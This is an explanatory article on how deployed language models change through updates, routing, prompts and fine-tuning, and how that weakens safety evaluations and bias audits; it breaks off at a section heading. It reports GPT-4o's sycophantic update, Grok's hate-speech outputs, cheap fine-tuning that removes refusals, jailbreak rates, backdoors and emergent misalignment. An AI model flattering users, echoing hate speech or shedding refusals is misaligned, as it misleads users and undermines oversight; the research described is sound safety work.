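# Evaluation and accountability for deployed AI models and their updates

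## What changes in an AI model after it is released?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how it computes these probabilities. Training first adjusts the weights until the model predicts ordinary text well. A later stage of training, called post-training, adjusts them until the model follows instructions and refuses the requests its developer wants it to refuse.

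A model's weights do not change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that a released model does not learn from its users. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name from last week, software has looked up the name and added it to the text the model reads. A developer may later train on what users did, but that produces a new set of weights that replaces the old one all at once.

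Developers keep changing a model after it is deployed, meaning that people outside the development team can use it. Every so often they launch a new generation, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4, and publish new test results. Between generations they make incremental updates, which are changes to a deployed model or the system around it that the developer does not present as a new generation. Most safety testing happens before release, so it matters how much of that evidence still holds after later updates.

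### One request, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. The chain pays a developer to use its model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. A customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. This example is simplified, and the order of the steps varies by provider.

The pharmacy's software sends the question along with a model name. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, or it may be an alias, which stays the same while the snapshot behind it can change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced deepseek-chat, an alias used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A pharmacy whose software had used that alias from the start would have been switched to each new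 release without changing its code.

In some products, the request next goes to a router, which picks one of several models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. If OpenAI adjusted the router to send more health questions to the fast model, users would get different answers even though neither model had changed.

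A safety classifier may then screen the question. This is usually a smaller model that scores text for signs of harmful content, such as self-harm or weapons-making, and blocks text that scores too high. Another may screen the answer before the user sees it. The provider can tighten or loosen these filters without changing the main model. The same model can also have different filters on different platforms. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API has no such default.

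If the question passes, software assembles the model's input. The system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions for every conversation, comes first, followed by the pharmacy's own instructions. A search step called retrieval may add a leaflet on drug interactions, and the customer's question comes last. The model processes all of this as one text, so adding a sentence to the system prompt or updating the leaflet changes the input to every later conversation.

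The weights come into play only at this point. Suppose the answer depends on the customer's prescription record. The model writes a request for the record in a set format, and the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times before the model produces an answer. Adding a tool to the harness can matter more than changing the prompt. For example, an assistant that could previously only explain how to renew a prescription can renew one if it is given access to the ordering system.

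Other changes alter the model's weights. The developer may train the model further, for example to improve its coding or make it less wordy. It may also train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, and serve the smaller model under the old alias. Whoever hosts the model may use quantization, which means storing each weight at lower precision. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version is much cheaper to run, but the rounding shifts the model's probabilities slightly and sometimes changes what it writes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI served one of OpenAI's openly released models in a 4-bit format, while its competitor Groq served the same model at an undisclosed precision.

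The pharmacy can change weights too. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand past exchanges with pharmacists. The resulting fine-tuned variant answers that customer's requests, and everyone else's still go to the original.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a released model into three layers. The model layer includes further training, distillation and quantization. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API version of the same model. They argue that current rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer, where a provider can alter what users experience without renaming the model.

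### What a test before release measures

An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the responses. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. Others measure propensity, meaning what it tends to do in ordinary use.

Testers can easily confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. The Oxford Martin piece gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant named CodeBot. Its testers ask whether it can generate malware and record "no" because it refuses. But the refusal is evidence of what CodeBot tends to do. To learn whether it could write malware, testers have to get past the refusal, perhaps by using a copy that never had refusal training, and then give the model good tools, careful instructions and many attempts. This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the reliability of a capability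 result depends on how well it is done.

The distinction between what a model can do and what it will do matters for updates because a change can affect one without the other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives two scenarios for a version of CodeBot that keeps learning from its users. In one, it learns exploitation techniques from conversations with security researchers, so its capability rises. In the other, most users who object to a refusal turn out to have good reasons, so CodeBot gradually learns to comply when users object. It then refuses less often but is no more skilled. A stricter classifier reduces the number of harmful answers that reach users but doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

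Developers report a model's test results and safeguards in a system card, published when the model is released. Abraham and Bucknall report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has forty pages and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred. A developer may later publish an addendum that extends the card to a newer version of the model.

A safety framework often underlies the card. This is the developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for responding to the results. In essence, it is a set of conditional promises that depend on which version is in force. *Silent Revision* (2026), a comparison of successive versions of these plans, quotes a clause that defines a notably more capable model as one with at least four times its predecessor's "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing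 power used for training with the efficiency of the training method. It also quotes a clause under which the developer would not release a model whose risk it rated "high". A later version of that clause permits release once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

A test result applies to one configuration of a model on one date. The configuration includes the snapshot, the system prompt, the tools, the state of the classifiers and the number of attempts. The number of attempts can greatly change the result even when the weights stay the same. If a model solves a certain hacking task in 5% of attempts, then with fifty independent attempts and some way to recognise success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

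Developers sometimes evaluate a configuration that no customer can use. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7, the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of a model's capabilities, but it means that readers can't treat every number in the card as a measurement of the released model.

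The date of an evaluation matters even when the developer changes nothing, because users find better ways to get work out of a model. If models began to learn continuously while in use, a result would start to become outdated on the day of release. The Oxford Martin piece treats this as a future problem, because continual learning has not arrived at scale in the most advanced models and its author thinks it is still a fair way off.

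### How common updates are

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, tried to count updates to released AI models and collected 143 entries from the changelogs (public lists of changes) of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The study classified 61.1% of the updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and 4.8% as concentrating on improving safety and security. Its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, appeared soon after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

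The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and related each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Systemic risk means harm that can spread widely because so many people and products depend on the same model. Three kinds of update concern The Future Society most: expanding what a model can do, as when Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer outputs; adding a feature, as when Mistral gave its chatbot web search; and bringing a model to a new platform, as when Google launched its Gemini app on iPhones.

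As the iPhone example shows, an update counted in the 61.1% may put a model in front of more people without changing what it can do. "Could increase" is the researchers' judgement about what a type of update might lead to, and the summary reports no measured rise in danger to support it. It also omits the coding rules and how often two coders agreed. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of entries out of 143 (87 entries would make 60.8%, and 88 would make 61.5%), perhaps because the researchers counted individual changes within entries. The 61.1% is best read as a rough sign that most logged updates added abilities, features or reach.

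The 4.8% figure needs similar care, because providers can include safety work in a general update or leave it out of the changelog. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has become worse or which behaviour has changed. The study did find that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. These gains provide stronger evidence than the risk labels do that incremental updates can add up to a substantial change.

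The study's window closed in January 2025, and turnover appears to have quickened since. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the working life of a commercial model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. Changes made to a model without renaming it seem to be unevenly spread. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months, checking for shifts in the probabilities that the models gave to single tokens. It detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, so about 85% of the endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are openly available.

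### Three cases

For the purposes of safety evidence, these changes fall into three cases. One is an updated model, where the developer puts new weights behind an existing product by further training, distilling or quantizing the model, or by pointing its alias to a different version. The developer has both the old and new versions and can run the same tests on each.

A fine-tuned variant is a copy of the model that has been trained further, while the original stays unchanged. The customer often chooses the training data and knows the intended use, while the developer has the original test results. Neither may be able to test the variant properly.

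A model's capabilities can also improve when its surroundings change but the model itself does not. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and divides them by origin. Inference gains come from spending more computation on each answer. With a new technique of this kind, Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gains come from tools and harnesses. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gains come from something the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise, so they are the hardest to test for in advance.

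Goemans and colleagues concede that most systems built on top of a model do not extend what the best models can do, and that testing the model itself remains necessary. But they argue that developers cannot foresee every harness or technique that outsiders will build after release, and that many of these cost very little compared with training a new model. If they are right, a developer has reason to re-evaluate a model even if it has not changed it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already suggested repeating a lightweight risk assessment of deployed models before any large update and at regular intervals, such as every three months.

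## How much can an update change what a model does?

In the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many users became convinced that it was getting worse, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4 by putting the same questions to both, which was possible because OpenAI offered a snapshot of each through its API.

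Some behaviour changed a great deal between the March and June snapshots. The March snapshot directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to decline, and the June snapshot answered 5%. With those questions wrapped in a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), the figures were 78% and 31%. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, the March snapshot picked an answer 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 22.1%.

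The update made GPT-4 better at solving programming problems but worse at obeying the instruction to return only code. The researchers gave each snapshot 50 easy problems and sent the output straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run code with those marks in it. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June score rose to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%.

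AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* had raised this objection to an earlier version of the paper, which did not check whether the code was correct. It also criticised that version's test of whether numbers were prime, because every number in the test was prime. Its own test of 500 composite numbers found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 numbers of each kind, and accuracy still falls from 84% to 51%. But they drew their composites from all those in a range, so many are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while AI as Normal Technology had removed every number with a factor below 30. The revised result supports little more than the conclusion that the March snapshot could probably spot the easy composites.

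A formatting change is still a failure for a company whose software runs the model's code automatically. Average scores can hide such changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT on standard benchmarks and found that scores moved in steps, with stable months between them, as one would expect if OpenAI replaced the model from time to time. Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts in that study were below 5%.

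### An audit repeated after a year

A fall in accuracy is a nuisance for users, but a change in bias can also undermine evidence that a company has given to a regulator. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026), a single-author preprint, examines whether an audit of a commercial language model still describes that model a year later.

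Facchini built a simple investment tool that gave a model a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, and prompted it to decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The 216 profiles covered every combination of two genders, six origin groups, two levels of education and three university countries, with three names for each combination of gender and origin. Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

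The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, in September 2026, covered six, and the third, five weeks later, ran six models on six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over thirteen months.

By September 2026, Facchini could still access only one of the four original models in the same way. The table gives each model's preference for elite founders as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

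| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Elite preference, September 2025 | Elite preference of its successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | OpenAI still served it; shutdown due January 2027 | 0.47 | 0.34 (gpt-5.6-sol) |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 (gemini-3.7-flash) |
| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 (mistral-large-2512) |
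| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813) |

The remaining model, gpt-4.1, had the same dated identifier in both years, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. In 2025 it gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. A year later the gap was €12,966, and the effect had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37. French names had an advantage of 0.30 over White American names in 2025, but it had disappeared a year later. The penalties for having attended a Chinese or a British university instead of an American one had shrunk by 60% and 79%, respectively.

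These individual changes are less certain than they look. Each run used only 36 names, with 150 calls per name, so a model's quirk about one name can look like a bias about a whole group. Several of the changes were statistically significant when Facchini treated every call as a separate observation, but none were once Facchini grouped the calls by name and corrected for testing nine effects. A joint test of all nine effects still gave a p-value of 0.005, meaning differences this large would occur about once in 200 repetitions if nothing had changed. That p-value may be a little too low, since it appears to come from a standard formula that tends to overstate significance when there are few groups of calls.

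Because Facchini used the same names in both years, the call-by-call comparison is good evidence that the model's answers to these particular prompts changed. But the grouped analysis shows that an auditor who had chosen other names might not have found the same changes in bias. The repeat after five weeks helps to separate the year's changes from short-term variation. The elite effect barely moved in those five weeks (0.37 to 0.38), but for three of the nine effects, the change over the year was not much larger than the change over five weeks.

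Facchini cannot say why the answers changed. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model, or served a different model under the same identifier. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect outputs. Facchini's logs from 2025 didn't record which model had answered each call, so the evidence that those answers came from gpt-4.1 is the code that Facchini ran at the time.

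The preference for elite founders persisted across all the models. It appeared in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, which covered models from five developers, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round. All three exceptions involved gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to value an elite degree. The preference served as a test case because it was large enough to track.

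The preference for elite founders varied much more in size and form than in direction. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement. Mistral's effect size (d) in the table more than doubled, even though the gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation and the new model's amounts varied much less.

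Facchini tested only the two OpenAI models on the same day. Facchini tested the other successors a year after the models they replaced, so those comparisons mix the effect of a new model with anything else that changed in that year. On elite preference, only the DeepSeek difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across all the pairs and effects.

Facchini uses this to develop a theory of how audit evidence expires. Models trained on similar data can share a bias that outlasts any one of them, but an audit describes only what one model identifier returned on one date. If the company relying on the audit does not control the model, the provider decides when the evidence stops being true, and nothing in the audit shows that it has. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have this problem, because nobody else can change the model.

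The providers' documents support the claim about control. Facchini read the public policies and contracts of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Mistral's policy promised six months' notice before retiring a model, but the company gave three months for the model in the study. OpenAI also gave three months for gpt-4.1 instead of its standard six, though its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash and announced the change in a changelog. After that, an audit of gemini-3.7-flash no longer described the model that users reached under that name.

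Facchini suggests testing a whole family of models for a shared bias. Such a test would have predicted the direction of the elite preference quite well, but not its size, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the sixteen runs. A regulator usually needs to know whether a disparity is large enough to matter.

There are also reasons to wait for a replication. Facchini formulated the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and repeated the test only once for each model. One Claude model's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same identifier, but gpt-5.6-sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so some models may simply be unstable. Facchini also used Claude to draft much of the text and to help code the providers' documents. He writes that "one of the authors" independently checked the irregular responses, but the paper lists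 only one author.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Facchini had to infer a change from the outside, but OpenAI has given its own account of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It is a rare description of how a harmful change gets through a developer's own tests. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

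OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) said that the company had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) described the training in more detail.

OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights determine which behaviour training favours. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes such as those to memory and the freshness of the training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been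 limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours honesty. A new signal is based on thumbs-up clicks, which users give more often to flattery, and it scores the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signal gets a third of the total weight, the honest answer scores about 0.67 and the flattering one 0.70. Training now favours flattery, although the main signal's scores have not changed.

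Before release, OpenAI ran the update through its usual checks. The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, and an A/B test generally looked good. The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

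Some of the expert testers, OpenAI employees who talk to each new model before launch, did report that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. That was weak evidence about sycophancy, because the test measured whether users liked the responses, and people tend to like flattery. It therefore measured much the same thing as the reward signal that had helped cause the problem.

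The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It could deploy that change immediately, but restoring the previous version, which it began on Monday, took about 24 hours because it had to replace the weights carefully for so many users.

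OpenAI then changed its process. It said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even on the strength of qualitative evidence;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release checks;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

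It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

These accounts are candid, but OpenAI wrote them about itself within days of the event. Neither gives a sycophancy score for the old or the new version, so an outsider can't tell how large the change was. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal. The company may also find its new commitments hard to keep when A/B test results look good.

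### Grok: when only the instructions change

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to text that its software put in front of the model. Grok answers posts on the social network X. In May it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and circumvented the company's review process to do so. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. It had reversed the change by the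 next day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to software that feeds the chatbot had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI identified these lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which one causes an effect. xAI said the instructions led Grok to echo whatever was in the thread, including hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

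xAI apparently had tests that were meant to catch this sort of problem. An unofficial copy of its statement on the website *Groks instructies* includes a passage on testing before release. xAI writes there that it tests the language model alone and then again with Grok's prompt and tools, using the kinds of users found on X. It adds that the July failure was independent of the underlying model, but does not explain why the tests missed it. One possibility is that xAI tested new models and new prompts more thoroughly than changes to the code that assembles the prompt. The company said that it had since added monitoring and further checks before release.

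Publishing the prompts did not help much either. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI may not have hidden the line, since old code had added it automatically. But anyone who relied on the published prompt would have been wrong about the instructions the model was given.

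The accounts of both incidents come largely from xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a more controlled test by the New York Times. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved more than half the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage from the Times quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

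This is good evidence that a prompt alone can shift a model's political answers, sometimes in ways the prompt's writer did not intend. But it does not reproduce what users saw on X, where Grok's input also included the surrounding posts and, for those 16 hours, the revived instructions.

It is also hard to tell from these cases how often updates do harm. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. One bad update in five or six would be a worrying rate, but it is based on a single event and leaves out smaller changes and every other developer. The failures of GPT-4o and Grok became known because they were bizarre and users posted screenshots of them. An update that made a model slightly worse at advising people about debt would probably attract no attention, and nobody has counted such cases. But most updates may well be harmless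 or beneficial, and those attract little attention too.

### Changes in what a model can do

The GPT-4o and Grok failures were changes in what the models tended to do. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology argued that updates would probably leave a model's capabilities largely unchanged. Its reasoning was that a model acquires its capabilities in the first stage of training, which developers don't repeat, while post-training brings some of them out and suppresses others. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it fits less well with the large average gains in mathematics that The Future Society found in updated models.

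More recently, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a test range, a simulated network for measuring how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. In April 2026 the model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. In May a later checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during development) completed it in 6 of 10.

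The success rate doubled, but ten runs are too few to establish that the model had improved. If nine successes were distributed at random among two groups of ten runs, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. To distinguish reliably between true success rates of 30% and 60%, the Institute would need roughly forty runs of each checkpoint. The result is a good reason to test later checkpoints, but it doesn't reliably show how much this one improved.

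The gain might also matter less than it seems to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success with the April checkpoint and a 99% chance with the later one.

Measured capability can change just as much when the weights stay the same. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the text the model keeps in view.

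These scores are for one model on one benchmark, and a harness that helps with puzzles may help little with biology or hacking. Still, anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated Astra's abilities. The gap is a large example of the systems gains that Goemans and colleagues describe, and a test for dangerous capabilities that used a basic harness could miss an equally large gain.

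An update can also make an old test worse at showing what a model can do. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0% in March 2023. In June the same request made almost no difference, because the new snapshot answered without going through the steps. When they connected GPT-4 to software that searched Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March snapshot often failed to use the format the software required, so the software rejected even correct answers. A developer that repeats last year's test on this year's model can therefore get a lower score from a more capable model, unless it also adapts the prompts and the harness.

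## What happens to the safety evidence when a model is fine-tuned?

OpenAI reversed its faulty GPT-4o update within days, but a developer can't always withdraw a fine-tuned variant of its model. The developer's published tests also didn't cover the variant's weights. Who can test or withdraw the variant depends on who trained it and who holds the new weights.

| Who does the training | Who can test the variant | Who can withdraw it | Which system card describes it |
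|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, to make a specialised variant | The developer, with all its internal tests | The developer | The developer's card or addendum for the variant |
| A customer, through a provider's service | The provider, which has the safety tests, and the customer, which knows the intended use | The provider or the customer | Usually none, since the developer's card describes the original |
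| Anyone with downloaded weights | Whoever did the training, and anyone who gets a copy | Nobody, once copies have spread | Usually none, though the developer may have estimated the worst case |

To fine-tune a model through a provider's service, a customer uploads a set of examples. The provider trains the model on its own machines and sends the customer the address of the new variant, but not its weights.

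### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affected refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had only recently opened to fine-tuning, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful.

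Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the examples did not cover. Another set of ten examples contained nothing openly harmful but had much the same effect on both models tested. A provider that screened training data only for harmful content would probably have accepted that set.

Customers can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Refusals weakened, though less, when Qi and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students, trusts the developer's safety training, and never checks whether the tutor still refuses what it should.

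The training objective helps to explain this. Each example consists of a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Fine-tuning searches for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the customer's desired answer, so the sum is small when these probabilities are high. The sum does not measure whether the model keeps its other behaviors. If a pharmacy supplies 5,000 questions about medicines and no dangerous requests, the sum does not penalize weight changes that also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

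The cause of the erosion is less certain. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier safety training, as neural networks often do when they learn something new. They also suggest that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

These results come from 2023 models and OpenAI's 2023 service. The researchers told OpenAI about them before publication, and the company has had three years to improve its checks, so a current service may not be as cheap to compromise. But better checks by a provider don't protect models whose weights have been downloaded. The researchers also warn that backdoors could undermine an audit of a fine-tuned model. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase, that sets off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may find nothing wrong.

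### Why training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere

Testers know to look for a loss of refusals, but fine-tuning can also cause failures they may not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole the answer did not mention. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that said AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

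In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Training on insecure code did not have the effect either when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The code in those examples was just as flawed, which suggests that the model had learned something from the apparent intent behind the answers. The misaligned models also behaved differently from models trained to comply with harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

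Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from the same year, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the models for an explanation. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to characters, including a toxic one that the harmful fine-tuning had strengthened. On this account, the easiest way for a model to learn to give bad answers on one subject is to act more like a character who gives bad answers in general. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so developers who notice the problem may be able to fix it with little extra training.

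The effect varies a lot between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied this variation through the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Activations recorded before the narrow training could be used to predict how well the model would behave on particular questions afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for unrelated questions in directions that overlapped moderately or highly with the shifts for the training prompts. This fits the idea that the model learns one broad change and applies it widely.

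Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to see whether the model could learn it without the side effects. They found no convincing run in which the model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This result covers only one task, but it suggests that a customer cannot count on gentler training settings to avoid the problem.

If the prediction method also works on other models, testers could concentrate on the questions most likely to produce failures. Until then, a short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a variant gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions, a test of 50 randomly chosen questions has a 36% chance of finding no failures (0.98⁵⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 questions.

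These experiments used deliberately bad training data. Few businesses would knowingly train a model on sabotaged code or dangerous medical advice, though a company that used years of unchecked support transcripts might do something similar by accident. The experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning does. The results with Alpaca and Dolly come closer to ordinary use, but they concern only refusals. Without a certified limit on what an update may change, the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which behaviors can go untested.

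### Worst-case testing before an open release

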